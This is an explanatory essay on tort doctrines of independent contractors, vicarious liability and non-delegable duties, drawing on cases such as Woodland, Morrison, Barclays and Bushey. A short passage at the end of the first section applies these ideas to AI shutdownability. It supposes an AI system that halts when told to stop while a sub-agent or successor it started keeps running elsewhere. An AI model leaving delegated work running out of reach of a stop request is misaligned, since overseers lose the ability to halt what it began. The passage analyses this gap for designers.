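# Non-delegable duties, vicarious liability and an AI's duty to stay possible to shut down

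## How the law ordinarily treats harm done through someone else

Tort law is the part of private law that lets a person who suffers a wrong, such as a careless injury, claim compensation from whoever is responsible. Usually that is the person who did the harm. Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties are the two main doctrines that common-law courts use to hold someone else liable, typically an employer, a school, a hospital or a landowner. Designers of AI systems face a related problem, because an AI system can now hand parts of its work to other AI systems.

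Suppose a householder hires a competent builder to mend her roof. She checks his references, and nothing about the job is unusual. The builder carelessly leaves a loose slate near the edge, and it slides off and injures a neighbour. The neighbour can sue the builder but will normally get nothing from the householder, even though she wanted and paid for the work that put him at risk. The householder is the delegator, the person who hands over a task, and the builder is her delegate. He is also an independent contractor, meaning he works for others as a separate business and not as an employee.

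The English Court of Appeal decided a similar case, *Salsbury v Woodland*, in 1969. A householder had hired a contractor to remove a large tree from his garden (a hawthorn, according to Casemine's commentary on the case, *Limitations on Vicarious Liability*). The tree brought down telephone wires, and Michael Salsbury was severely injured in the accident that followed. The trial judge held the householder liable, but the Court of Appeal reversed that finding. It accepted that a landowner may have to answer for a contractor whose work is "extra-hazardous", meaning dangerous even when skilled people do it with caution, but held that felling this tree was not work of that kind. A motorist who had failed to notice the wires remained liable for his own carelessness.

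### The independent-contractor rule

That result follows from the independent-contractor rule, under which a person who engages an independent contractor is generally not liable for torts the contractor commits while doing the work. In the 2010s the rule's future looked uncertain because English courts had begun to hold organisations liable for people who were not employees but whose position resembled an employee's. In *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*, Redmond and Cross (2020) ask whether the rule survived those changes. The courts answered that question in a case against Barclays Bank.

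That case was the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays required job applicants to pass a medical examination, and for years it sent them to Dr Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor who saw them in a consulting room at his home. The 126 claimants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them there. Two lower courts held the bank vicariously liable for any assaults the claimants could prove. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The bank had booked the appointments and chosen the questions on the report form, but Dr Bates was in business on his own account. He took a fee for each report, had no retainer, and could refuse an examination. Lady Hale thought much the same would be true of window cleaners or auditors.

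The decision also shows how the rule can leave claimants without compensation. They sued the bank after Dr Bates had died. When a contractor is dead, bankrupt or uninsured, the person harmed may have nobody worth suing except whoever hired the contractor. Morgan (2015), in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, argues that there is "undoubtedly a case" for vicarious liability for contractors now that businesses and public bodies outsource so many of their functions, but English courts have not adopted it.

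Lord Sumption gave two reasons for the rule in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson that is unrelated to the tree case despite the shared name. The first is that negligence law is based on fault, so a person is liable for her own carelessness and generally not for what other people do. The second is that the person who engages a contractor does not usually control the surroundings in which the contractor causes the injury. Neither reason depends on the contractor being blameless or the victim deserving less. The householder is not liable because the neighbour cannot show that the householder herself was careless.

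### What the delegator still has to do

A person who engages a contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence, assuming she chose the contractor with care (Low 2015, *Non-delegable Duty of Care*). If the householder had picked a man she knew to be incompetent, the neighbour could sue her for that choice.

Courts have applied this to ordinary commercial arrangements. In *Colin Facey Boats Limited v A Pank and Sons Limited and Another* (1997), a firm took on a rewiring job that was not straightforward and passed it to a subcontractor, whose careless work led to a substantial fire. The Court of Appeal held the firm liable because it had failed to choose someone with suitable skill. Counsel worried that the decision would make anyone who recommends a contractor a guarantor of the contractor's work, and Otton LJ sought to allay that fear. Negligent selection means that the person choosing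 failed to take proper care, and a bad result does not prove that they did.

How carefully someone must check a contractor depends on the danger of the work. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a volunteer at a bonfire night was severely injured when a firework device exploded as he was filling it. Two men had agreed to run the display for no payment. Litigation Letter's *Cricket club liable for firework injury* reports that there was no public liability insurance and no written safety plan. An occupier in the club's position can usually avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care in choosing its contractors, but this club was liable because it had made no proper checks. The Court of Appeal treated insurance as relevant evidence of whether the club had chosen a reasonably competent contractor. A year later, in *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling*, the same court found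 for a club owner where the danger was less serious. The owner had left door security to a subcontractor whose doormen were licensed by the local authority, and had no duty to enquire further except in exceptional circumstances. A delegator can apparently rely largely on someone else's competent vetting.

There is a good deal of English law on how to choose a delegate, but rather less on how closely to supervise one. A householder who watched the builder balance slates on the edge and said nothing might well be at fault herself, but there is surprisingly little authority on the point. Low's list of open problems in the subject includes why courts have hardly ever dealt with a delegator's duty to supervise an independent contractor.

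An argument about causation once seemed to free the delegator more completely. In the classic account, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, harm belongs to a second person who makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation that someone else created. If a man leaves a ladder against a wall and a burglar uses it, the burglar's decision is an intervening act, a later free choice that may end the earlier actor's legal responsibility. The principle has a moral basis in the idea that a free agent's choices look like part of that agent's impact on the world and nobody else's. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also called *Causation in the Law*, describes marking out each agent's impact as one function of causal talk. Courts do not always follow the principle. In *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1999), a prisoner on suicide watch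 killed himself, and the House of Lords held that the police had a duty to prevent this. Lord Hoffmann thought it "self-contradictory" to recognise such a duty and then deny causation because the victim had acted deliberately. Lord Hobhouse dissented on the ground that the act was voluntary. The principle also fits the careless builder poorly, because the builder chose no injury and exploited nothing. The householder is protected because she was not at fault herself, and she loses that protection if her duty covers more than her own conduct.

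### Three routes to the delegator

A neighbour who wants compensation from the householder can try three arguments, and they differ in whose wrong he has to prove.

He can allege that she was herself at fault, but he must then prove that she was careless, for example in choosing or instructing the builder, and that her carelessness led to the injury. Proving that the builder was careless is not enough. Proving that she chose badly is also not enough if the builder did the job well and the slate fell for an unrelated reason.

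The neighbour can allege vicarious liability (American lawyers also call it respondeat superior), which is liability, without fault, for another person's tort because of one's relationship with that person. He must prove that the builder committed a tort. The householder has committed none and, as the UK Supreme Court noted in *Woodland*, may not even have owed the neighbour the relevant duty; she is liable as a matter of public policy. The neighbour must also show that the builder was her employee or something close to it, which an independent builder is not, and that the tort was sufficiently connected with that relationship.

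Alternatively, the neighbour can allege that the householder owed him a non-delegable duty. Despite the name, she may delegate the work, as people under such duties usually do, but if the delegate breaches the duty, the breach counts as hers. The neighbour must therefore prove carelessness in the work, but he sues for the householder's own wrong. In a 1995 case, Lord Browne-Wilkinson considered that a hospital could breach its duty to a patient through a staff member's negligent act even if the staff member personally owed the patient no duty. Vicarious liability could not produce that result, because the staff member would have committed no tort for which the hospital could be liable. Courts impose non-delegable duties only exceptionally, in a scattered group of cases involving hazards and in relationships of care that meet the five conditions set out in *Woodland*.

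Claimants can argue both direct negligence and breach of a non-delegable duty in the same case. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory. The claimants argued that the hospital had itself been negligent and that, even if it had not, its duty was non-delegable, so it was liable for the laboratory's negligence. The trial judge rejected the second argument but still assigned a third of the liability to the hospital. The Court of Appeal then dismissed the claim against the hospital. The UK Supreme Court approved that outcome in *Woodland* because the hospital was not treating the patient and so had never taken her into its care.

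A delegator who loses on any of these arguments does not necessarily bear the cost in the end. Lord Blackburn, the nineteenth-century judge who did most to shape the English doctrine, pointed out that the delegator may bargain with the contractor for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse her, but cannot use that bargain to defeat the injured neighbour's claim. In practice, a non-delegable duty often determines whether the delegator or the neighbour bears the risk that the contractor cannot pay.

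### Three grades of duty

The arguments about fault and non-delegable duty differ over what the householder owed. A *duty of own care* requires only that she act carefully herself, including in choosing and supervising delegates. A *duty that care be taken* is broken whenever care is not taken in the task, whoever fails to take it. Non-delegable duties are usually of this kind. A *duty of result* is broken whenever the required result is not achieved, even if everyone was careful.

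Lord Blackburn separated all three duties in *Hughes v Percival* (1883), which the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Woodland*. Hughes was having his house rebuilt, and the plan tied the new building to the wall he shared with his neighbour, Percival. A builder negligently cut into that wall, and both houses partly collapsed. In Lord Blackburn's view, Hughes had to see that reasonable skill and care went into the operations that put the wall at risk, and he could not pass that responsibility to someone else by hiring them to do the work. This was more than a duty to choose a decent builder, but less than a duty of result, which would have required him to guarantee that the wall would come to no harm. The case differs from that of the loose slate because Hughes had a right to use the shared wall that no stranger would have had, and the duty came with that right.

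Statutes can also determine how strict a duty is. Morgan cites the Highways Act 1980 for a duty to ensure that care is taken and the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 for nearly absolute liability.

Applied to the roof, the grades give these answers:

| What happened | Duty of own care | Duty that care be taken | Duty of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The householder knowingly hired an incompetent builder, who carelessly left the slate loose | Broken | Broken | Broken |
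| She chose well, but the builder carelessly left the slate loose | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| She chose well and he worked carefully, but the slate had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found | Kept | Kept | Broken |

In the ordinary contractor case, the householder chose the contractor carefully but he did the work badly. Her liability to the neighbour then depends on whether she had a duty of own care or a duty that care be taken. Under a duty of own care, the neighbour has to investigate what she knew, whom she asked and what she checked. If her duty was that care be taken, the neighbour can examine the roof instead, because her careful choice is no defence. Lord Macmillan made this point in 1937 about mine owners who had appointed competent managers to keep their workers safe.

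The hidden flaw shows why Low insists that a non-delegable duty is not strict liability, which is liability without anyone's fault. The duty may feel strict to a householder who did everything right, but she pays only if someone was careless in the work. She owes nothing for an accident that no reasonable care would have prevented.

### The same gap in an AI system

An AI system has shutdownability if authorised humans can stop it and it does not prevent them. Such a system can still leave people unable to stop what it began. It may start or instruct a sub-agent, another AI system that does part of its task, or build or modify a successor, another AI system that carries on in its place. Suppose an operator then sends a stop request, which is an authorised human's instruction to stop work. The original system halts at once, but its sub-agent keeps running on another machine. If the original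 system had only a duty of own care, it may have met that duty, provided it chose and supervised the sub-agent sensibly. Under a duty that care be taken, it is in breach if anyone in the chain was careless about keeping the sub-agent stoppable. Under a duty of result, it is in breach simply because the work did not stop. No English court would hear a claim against the system itself, so its designers have to decide, before it delegates anything, which grade of duty it should follow.

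## An employer's liability for what an employee chooses to do: Bushey and Morrison

The neighbour in the roof example could not use vicarious liability because the builder ran his own business. If the builder had been the householder's employee, the householder would have had to pay for the damage from the loose slate, however carefully she had chosen him. Most people accept that result when an employee was clumsy on the job, but it is harder to accept when he did the damage on purpose, for his own reasons. A federal appeals court in New York held the employer liable in such a case, and half a century later the UK Supreme Court, in another, held that the employer was not liable.

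### The sailor and the drydock

In February 1963 the United States Coast Guard put the *Tamaroa*, a 210-foot ship, into a wooden floating drydock in Brooklyn owned by Ira S. Bushey & Sons for repairs. Such a dock sinks when its tanks fill with water and lifts the ship when workers pump them out. The crew still lived aboard, and the repair contract required Bushey to give them access at all times. Sailors returning from shore leave walked through the yard, climbed a ladder and followed the top of the dock wall to the gangway.

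Seaman Lane came back that way shortly after midnight on 14 March, after drinking heavily. He turned three large wheels on the dock wall about twenty times each, which opened the valves that let water into the tanks on one side of the dock. Nobody found out why he did it. Once aboard, he tried to tell two shipmates that he had "turned some valves", but one thought he was joking and the other walked away because he was drunk. By 12.50 the ship had slid off its blocks and fallen against the dock wall. The crew got ashore and nobody was hurt. Bushey claimed $750,000 from the government, which claimed twice as much from Bushey for the damage to the ship.

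Bushey's lawyers argued, among other things, that the engineering watch had been negligent in not listening to Lane, and the officers in not controlling him. The trial judge, Weinstein (1967), in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, partly agreed. The officers had a duty to take precautions against damage to Bushey's property and had taken none. The captain had not even told the crew to leave the yard's equipment alone. But neither failing had caused the loss. Once Lane was aboard, the watch had too little time to find the trouble and fix it, and reasonable supervision would probably not have stopped a man with an unblemished record from doing something so odd. Weinstein would not require officers to "lead sailors back to the ship by the hand". He instead held the government liable for Lane's own deliberate act.

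The government appealed, arguing that Lane had acted outside the scope of his employment. It relied on the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, an employee acts within the scope of employment only if he means, at least in part, to serve his employer. Courts had stretched this rule a long way. In a 1936 case, a drunken boatswain had knocked a man out of his bunk, told him to get to work and kept fighting. Judge Learned Hand concluded that the boatswain might have thought he was acting in the ship's interest.

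The appeal judge, Friendly (1968), in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, would not stretch the motive test to cover Lane, because nobody had suggested how Lane could have thought that turning the wheels would help the Coast Guard. He dropped the test instead. He thought a law that made employers pay for the drunken boatswain but not for the drunken seaman was unrealistic about the risks of running a ship. In his view, liability depended on whether the accident was "characteristic" of the employer's activities.

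This depends on a special sense of foreseeability. In negligence, a defendant has to foresee an unreasonable risk and guard against it. On Friendly's account, an employer should also expect the harm that its activity will produce over the long run despite every reasonable precaution. People take their tempers and bad habits to work, and sailors on leave drink. The Coast Guard could expect crewmen crossing the dock to do some damage, perhaps by pushing one of Bushey's men or kicking something into the water. It did not matter that nobody could have predicted a crewman turning the wheels.

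Friendly gave examples of harms his test would not cover. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or had caused an accident in the street on his way back, because the risks he posed there were no different from those posed by other people. It also would not have been liable if Lane had recognised the yard's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that quarrel would have been part of his domestic life.

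The answer, however, depends on how we describe the accident. It seems characteristic of a ship under repair that a sailor might damage the dock he has to cross, but no one would expect a man to flood a drydock for no reason. Judge Friendly chose the broader description and admitted that his rule "lacks sharp contours".

The American Law Institute later made the employee's purpose matter again. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee acts within that scope when he does work the employer assigned or follows a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. He acts outside it when his act is part of an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The test now considers the purpose of the whole course of conduct, not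 of a single act. Lane's case could fall on either side, because the Coast Guard required him to return to the ship and controlled how he did so, but turning the wheels served none of its purposes.

### The auditor and the payroll

Andrew Skelton was a senior auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain. In July 2013 the company gave him a verbal warning for minor misconduct, and he developed a grudge. That autumn the head of his team assigned him to send payroll data to KPMG, its outside auditors, as he had done the year before. For this he received the names, addresses, bank details and salaries of about 126,000 employees.

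Skelton sent KPMG the data as instructed, but he also copied it to his own USB stick. On 12 January 2014, at home, he put the details of 98,998 employees on a public file-sharing site, using an untraceable phone and Tor, software that can hide which computer someone is using. He had opened a false email account with the details of a colleague involved in the disciplinary proceedings, whom he wanted to frame. In March, on the day Morrisons was due to announce its financial results, he sent the data on discs to three newspapers. None published it, and one warned Morrisons, which got the file removed within hours. Skelton was sentenced to eight years in prison. Morrisons spent more than £2.26 million on the immediate aftermath, and 9,263 current and former employees sued it.

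The trial judge rejected every argument that Morrisons had itself done wrong, but still held it vicariously liable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Both courts relied on *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets plc* (2016), an earlier Supreme Court case involving the same company. A motorist had asked at a petrol station kiosk to have some documents printed. The attendant, Mr Khan, refused in racist and threatening language, followed him to his car, ordered him never to come back and assaulted him. The Supreme Court held Morrisons liable. Lord Toulson described the events as "an unbroken sequence" and said that Khan's motive was irrelevant. The lower courts in Skelton's case also found an unbroken sequence, from the handover of the data to the leak, and took Lord Toulson to mean that Skelton's wish to hurt his employer made no difference.

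In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, Reed (2020) held, with the agreement of the other four justices, that the lower courts had misread Lord Toulson. Skelton could not have leaked the data unless Morrisons had given it to him, but a job that merely gives an employee the opportunity to do wrong is not enough. Lord Toulson's "unbroken sequence" referred to the capacity in which Khan was acting. Throughout, Khan was purporting to keep an unwelcome customer off his employer's premises, so it did not matter why he had become so angry.

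Reed applied the test from Lord Nicholls's judgment in *Dubai Aluminium Co Ltd v Salaam* (2002). The court identifies what the employer authorised the employee to do, then decides whether the wrong was so closely connected with those acts that it may "fairly and properly" be regarded as done in the ordinary course of his employment. Skelton's authorised task was to collate the data and send it to KPMG. He had finished that task weeks before the leak and published the data to pursue a vendetta, so Morrisons was not liable.

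The test is close to circular, because a wrong counts as part of the job if one can properly regard it as part of the job. Lord Nicholls conceded that the test gives no guidance on how close the connection has to be. Lord Reed answered that judges must take that guidance from decided cases, not from their own sense of justice.

### Deliberate wrongs and frolics

Reed took his main distinction from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a man knocked down by a cart sued the driver's master. Baron Parke explained that a master is liable if the driver goes out of his way while on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not if the driver is "going on a frolic of his own". An employee's disobedience therefore does not protect the employer, and neither does the employee's intent to do harm.

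Two police shootings show that an employer's vicarious liability can depend on whether the employee was purporting to do his job. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), an officer left his post, went to the bar where his partner worked and found her with another man. He fired his service revolver and injured a bystander. The government was not vicariously liable, although he was on duty, within his jurisdiction and using a police gun. In *Bernard v Attorney General of Jamaica* (2004), an officer also shot someone with a service revolver, but he was purporting to carry out his duties, and the state was liable.

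Small differences in the facts can decide whether an employer is liable. In *Warren v Henlys Ltd* (1948), a petrol station attendant wrongly suspected a customer of trying to leave without paying, and the two men quarrelled. The customer fetched a police officer and then said he would report the attendant to his employer, and the attendant punched him. The trial judge called this "an act entirely of personal vengeance" and held that the employer was not liable. Reed agreed that the attendant was pursuing private ends, but was unconvinced by the judge's further remark that the punch had no connection with the attendant's duties. The customer would have had a claim if the attendant had punched him while ordering him off the forecourt, and that distinction is hard to explain to the person who was hit.

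An employer can be liable for what an employee does outside working hours and away from the workplace. In *Bellman v Northampton Recruitment Ltd* (2018), a company's managing director was drinking with his staff at a hotel after their Christmas party. When an employee challenged him about a recent appointment, the director insisted that he made the decisions, then assaulted the employee. The company was liable because the director was asserting his authority as a manager.

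Unlike all these employees, Skelton was trying to harm his employer. Reed knew of no earlier case in which anyone had argued that an employer should be liable for a wrong designed specifically to harm it.

Friendly looked at the risks that come with the employer's activity, while Reed looked at whether the employee was acting on the employer's behalf. Each case might therefore have come out differently in the other court. Lane was not on Coast Guard business when he turned the wheels, and Morrisons escaped liability because of that kind of fact. Friendly might well have thought that leaks were a characteristic risk for a company that entrusts its whole payroll to one auditor. Skelton's grudge also came from discipline at work, not from his domestic life.

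### Relationship and link

Nobody disputed that Skelton was an employee. In other cases that is the main issue, and English courts treat it separately. A claimant must first show that the wrongdoer's relationship with the defendant was one of employment or akin to employment, and then that the link between the wrong and the job was close enough.

Evidence relevant to one issue may be irrelevant to the other. In a 2012 case about a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips listed five features of employment that make it fair to hold an employer liable, including the employer's ability to pay and its control over the worker. The trial judge in *Morrison* noted that all five were present. Lord Reed thought this was "nothing to the point", because the list helps a court decide whether someone who is not an employee is enough like one, not whether a particular wrong was part of the job.

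On the same day as *Morrison*, the Supreme Court decided the Barclays Bank case about the doctor who examined job applicants. The claimants lost at the relationship stage. Lady Hale held that a court need not go through Lord Phillips's five features, which are for doubtful cases, when the worker is clearly in business on his own account.

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), an elder of the congregation had raped the claimant at his home. The Supreme Court accepted that his unpaid role was akin to employment, because he did work that the organisation had assigned to him and that served its aims. But the claim failed because the rape was not closely enough connected to that role. He was not doing an elder's work at the time, and he was abusing his position as her close friend more than his position as an elder. The court also held that the ordinary close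 connection test applies to sexual abuse, although three years earlier Reed had described the version for such cases as "more tailored".

### Why a blameless employer should pay

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bazley v. Curry* (1999) is probably the fullest judicial attempt to explain why an employer who has done nothing wrong should pay at all. A non-profit foundation ran residential homes for troubled children, and an employee whose duties included bathing them and putting them to bed sexually abused children in his care. Justice McLachlin, writing for the court, held the foundation vicariously liable. She reasoned that an employer that brings a risk into the community in pursuit of its own aims should bear the cost when the risk turns into harm, even if it was not careless. She therefore asked whether the job had materially increased the risk of this kind of wrong. It had, because it gave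 the employee a parent's power over vulnerable children. Merely bringing employee and victim to the same place would not have been enough.

This is the enterprise-risk rationale, and it resembles Friendly's idea of characteristic accidents. It is attractive because any large undertaking will cause some harm over the years, however well people run it, and if the undertaking does not pay for that harm, the loss falls on whoever happened to be nearby.

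An employer's power to tell employees what to do does not explain why it is liable for their acts. Weinstein found that reasonable control would probably not have stopped Lane, and the government still had to pay. If liability were a penalty for poor control, an employer could escape it by proving that its control was good, and vicarious liability would be no different from ordinary negligence. Control does help courts decide who is an employee, and it is part of the definition in section 7.07.

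The employer's ability to pay is a weaker reason still. Friendly accepted that wider liability would spread losses, but held that a defendant's greater ability to pay cannot justify liability on its own. If it could, Barclays would have been liable for Dr Bates. This reason also doesn't fit *Bazley* very well, because the defendant there was a charity and the court refused to exempt charities.

McLachlin also relied on deterrence, reasoning that employers who have to pay will find ways to prevent abuse. Friendly had been sceptical of this argument in *Bushey*. Most modern drydocks had automatic locks on their valves, but Bushey's apparently had none. If dock owners had to bear such losses, their insurers might press them to fit locks, whereas making shipowners pay was much less likely to prevent another accident. The argument is stronger for a children's home, which can arrange for two adults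 to be present at bath time.

Enterprise risk holds up better in these comparisons than the other rationales, but it would justify more liability than the courts impose. Barclays's arrangement with Dr Bates, for example, exposed the applicants to much the same risk whether or not he was an employee. A defender of the rationale can reply that an independent contractor runs his own enterprise, which should carry its own risks and insure against them. That reply works for a firm of auditors or a window-cleaning company, but it did not help the people who sued after Dr Bates had died.

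### Australia stops at employment

In *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), the High Court of Australia declined to follow the English and Canadian courts. Father Bryan Coffey, an assistant priest in the Catholic diocese of Ballarat, sexually abused a child while carrying out pastoral duties. He was neither an employee nor an agent of the diocese, but the lower courts held it vicariously liable. All seven High Court judges disagreed, as Leder, O'Connor and colleagues report. Six of them also refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment, according to Law and Religion Australia's *Bishop not vicariously liable for abuse by clergy* (2024). Justice Gleeson would have allowed the extension in principle.

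The majority also rejected the reasoning that had supported the wider doctrine elsewhere. Lander & Rogers' *The High Court affirms vicarious liability is limited to employment relationships* explains that the court does not treat fault or the creation of risk as a reason to impose vicarious liability. The doctrine only attributes one person's liability to another. On this view, *Bazley* is wrong to base vicarious liability on the creation of risk.

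Australia now differs from Canada, New Zealand, England, Ireland and Singapore, which all accept vicarious liability for relationships akin to employment, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025). The Australian rule is easier to apply, and an organisation can tell in advance whose torts it may have to pay for. But the rule disadvantages people like DP, because it excludes a priest who has no contract of employment, even if he does his bishop's work every day under the bishop's authority. It also excludes volunteers, as Crown Law's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41* points out.

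Even the wider English doctrine depends on two facts that the injured person cannot control. First, the worker must have committed a tort. If Lane had stumbled against a defective valve without being careless, he would have committed none, and the Coast Guard would have owed Bushey nothing on this basis. Second, the worker must have the right relationship with the defendant, and the defendant usually chooses that relationship. Courts look at how people actually work, so a company gains little by calling its employees contractors, but it can buy the same service from an independent business instead of employing people. If Barclays had employed a doctor to examine recruits, it might have been liable for his assaults. Because it used a doctor with his own practice, the applicants, who had no say in the arrangement, had no claim against the bank.

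## A duty that stays with the school: Woodland v Essex

Annie Woodland was ten when she nearly drowned in a school swimming lesson. Like the applicants whom Barclays sent to Dr Bates, she had no say in who was in charge of her. The people in charge worked for an independent contractor, so she could not hold the council responsible for her school vicariously liable. She won because the council owed her a non-delegable duty. Outside older categories such as dangerous work, English courts now use the test from her case to decide when such a duty exists.

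### The lesson and the lawsuit

On 5 July 2000 a class from Whitmore Junior School in Basildon went to a public pool for its weekly swimming lesson, which was part of the curriculum. Essex County Council was the school's education authority. Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had a contract to provide the lessons and had engaged the people who ran them. Paula Burlinson taught the advanced group, which included Annie, and Deborah Maxwell was the lifeguard. Annie got into difficulty about halfway down the pool and suffered a cardiac arrest and serious brain damage from lack of oxygen.

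Annie sued through her father. Laws LJ explained in the Court of Appeal that her lawyers made the same three arguments open to the neighbour in the roof example: the council had chosen its contractor carelessly, it was vicariously liable, and it owed Annie a non-delegable duty. In October 2011 a High Court judge struck out the last two, rejecting them before trial because they would fail even if Annie's account of the facts was true. None of the three women was a council employee, and nobody appealed on vicarious liability. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge on the non-delegable duty by two to one, with Laws LJ dissenting. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in October 2013. Lord Sumption remarked that a trial would almost certainly have settled the point sooner.

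The case finally went to trial in the High Court in *Woodland v Maxwell & Anor* (2015), where Blake J had to work out how long Annie had been in trouble. Ms Burlinson estimated that Annie had been in the water for about 15 seconds in total. The judge found that it was at least 50 seconds, and that Annie had been taking in water for at least 30 of them, a few feet from her teacher. He relied partly on Annie's classmates, one of whom had written down that same night how she and a friend tried to pull Annie out. Ms Maxwell had never reached the lifeguard's chair. At trial she said for the first time that the lesson had begun before she arrived, but the judge did not accept that this had stopped her from watching the pool. He found both women negligent and held the council liable as a result.

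The women's insurance shows why Annie's lawyers had fought so long over the council's duty. Ms Burlinson had no insurance for this accident, and in late 2014 Mrs Stopford's insurer decided that her policy did not cover her as a provider of swimming teachers. Only Ms Maxwell had cover, through a professional association. If the judge had found that Ms Burlinson alone was careless, Annie might have won damages that Ms Burlinson could not pay.

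### The five features

Lord Sumption based his test on Denning LJ's 1951 minority opinion that a hospital which accepts a patient is responsible for whoever it gets to treat him, and on a line of Australian cases. In one of these, *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), the federal government had set up a school but left the state of New South Wales to run it and employ the teachers. The High Court of Australia still held the federal government liable when a pupil was injured, and Justice Mason thought it irrelevant that the government could not direct the staff.

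Lord Sumption also wanted to stop the exception from "eating up the rule", so the UK Supreme Court tied the duty to five features, all present in Annie's case.

The claimant must be a patient, a child, or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. Lord Sumption expected prisoners and care home residents to qualify too. Annie was ten and needed someone to watch her in deep water, however well she swam.

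The claimant must also have been in the defendant's custody, charge or care before anything went wrong, in a relationship that gives the defendant a positive duty to protect her. The school had to look after Annie, whereas a passer-by at the pool had only to avoid injuring her. The law required her parents to send her to school, and once there she had to do as the staff told her. In the Court of Appeal, Kitchin LJ had thought it important that the school did not control the pool. Lord Sumption answered that the relevant control was over the child. Under a non-delegable duty, a delegator can be liable "in spite of" having no control over the place.

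The claimant must have no control over how the defendant carries out its duty, whether personally, through employees or through contractors. Neither Annie nor her parents had chosen Mrs Stopford. Parents usually know little about these arrangements, and only the school can check whether the contractor is competent.

The defendant must have delegated a function integral to its positive duty, together with care and control of the claimant. Swimming was part of the teaching the school had undertaken to provide, and the lesson took place in school hours. The school passed control of the children to Mrs Stopford, and through her to Ms Burlinson. The council was therefore responsible for a teacher it had not engaged.

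Finally, the delegate must have been negligent in performing that function, not in something collateral to it. Ms Burlinson and Ms Maxwell were there to teach the children and keep them safe in the water, and they failed to notice that a child was drowning. If Ms Burlinson had carelessly driven into a pupil in the car park on her way home, the council would presumably not have been liable.

Low thinks these requirements are hard to satisfy and may have narrowed the law, if courts now apply them to relationships in which earlier judges had recognised a non-delegable duty. He describes a Singapore case, *BNM v National University of Singapore*, in which an employee drowned in his employer's pool. The court applied Lord Sumption's test, found most of the features missing, and held that the employer could delegate its duty to provide qualified lifeguards.

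The five features rest on the idea of an assumption of responsibility. A defendant assumes responsibility in this sense when the court can treat it as having taken on the job of seeing that anyone it delegates to will be careful, even if it never said so. Kitchin LJ pointed out that the council had never undertaken to teach swimming itself. Lord Sumption imputed the responsibility to the council from its relationship with its pupils, without relying on any such undertaking.

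### What the school does not have to answer for

The word "integral" excludes services that the school has only to arrange. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), a council hired a taxi firm to take children to and from school, and the firm was negligent. The council was not liable, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for transport. Lord Sumption explained a case about army families in the same way. The Ministry of Defence had contracted with a hospital to treat soldiers and their relatives, but it had only arranged their treatment and had never undertaken to provide it.

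A school is also not liable for people to whom it has given no control over the children. Lord Sumption's examples were bus drivers and the staff of theatres, zoos and museums that a class visits with its teachers. Lady Hale added ice-cream sellers. She thought a school might be liable for a bus driver if it had undertaken to provide transport and had put him, rather than a teacher, in charge of the pupils. The duty also does not cover holiday trips or other activities outside the curriculum and school hours.

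Because of these limits, the outcome depends on how one describes the school's job. Kitchin LJ had described Essex's job as finding a competent organisation to teach swimming, and on that description the council had done its duty. Lord Sumption, with good reason, described the job as teaching swimming, since the lesson was in the curriculum and the school could compel Annie to attend. But a council that wanted to limit its liability would have an incentive to say that it only arranges services, and Lady Hale accepted that courts would have to work out the boundary case by case.

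Even where the duty applies, the school is liable only if somebody was careless. Annie's rescuers thought she was still breathing and put her in the recovery position, when she probably needed resuscitation at once. A medical expert said at the trial that they had mistaken the reflex gasps that follow a cardiac arrest for breathing, but that this was not negligent by the standards of the time, so the mistake gave Annie no further claim against them or the council. The experts had also considered whether her heart had failed before she took in any water, but eventually agreed that the evidence for this was too weak. If her heart had failed first, and nobody could have saved her by watching more closely, the council would have owed her nothing.

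### Foster parents and dentists

In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the Supreme Court decided a claim by a woman whom the council had taken into care as a child in the 1980s and placed with foster parents. One foster parent abused her physically and emotionally, and another abused her sexually. The council had not been negligent in choosing or supervising them. Her case seemed strong under *Woodland* because she had been a child in the council's care, she had not chosen where to live, and the council had handed her to other people.

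The court nevertheless rejected the non-delegable duty. Lord Reed, giving the main judgment, thought that a duty to ensure that foster parents took reasonable care would be too broad and too demanding. Under the governing statute, a council could discharge its duty to accommodate a child by placing her with a foster family. The council had to arrange and monitor her care, but it did not have to provide her daily care itself. Lord Reed also worried about children whom a council places with their own parents or relatives. If the council had to pay for any carelessness by a child's mother, it would have a financial reason to keep the child away from her.

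The claimant won anyway, because the majority held the council vicariously liable. The council had recruited, trained and supervised the foster parents and paid their expenses. They looked after children as part of its child-care service and were not running a business of their own. Lord Hughes dissented on this point, partly because he feared the effect on placements with family and friends. Treating the same daily care as integral to the council's service for vicarious liability, but not as the council's own function for non-delegable duty, is a little awkward. Lord Reed's answer depends on the statute, which is a better guide to what a council must do than to how closely it works with foster parents.

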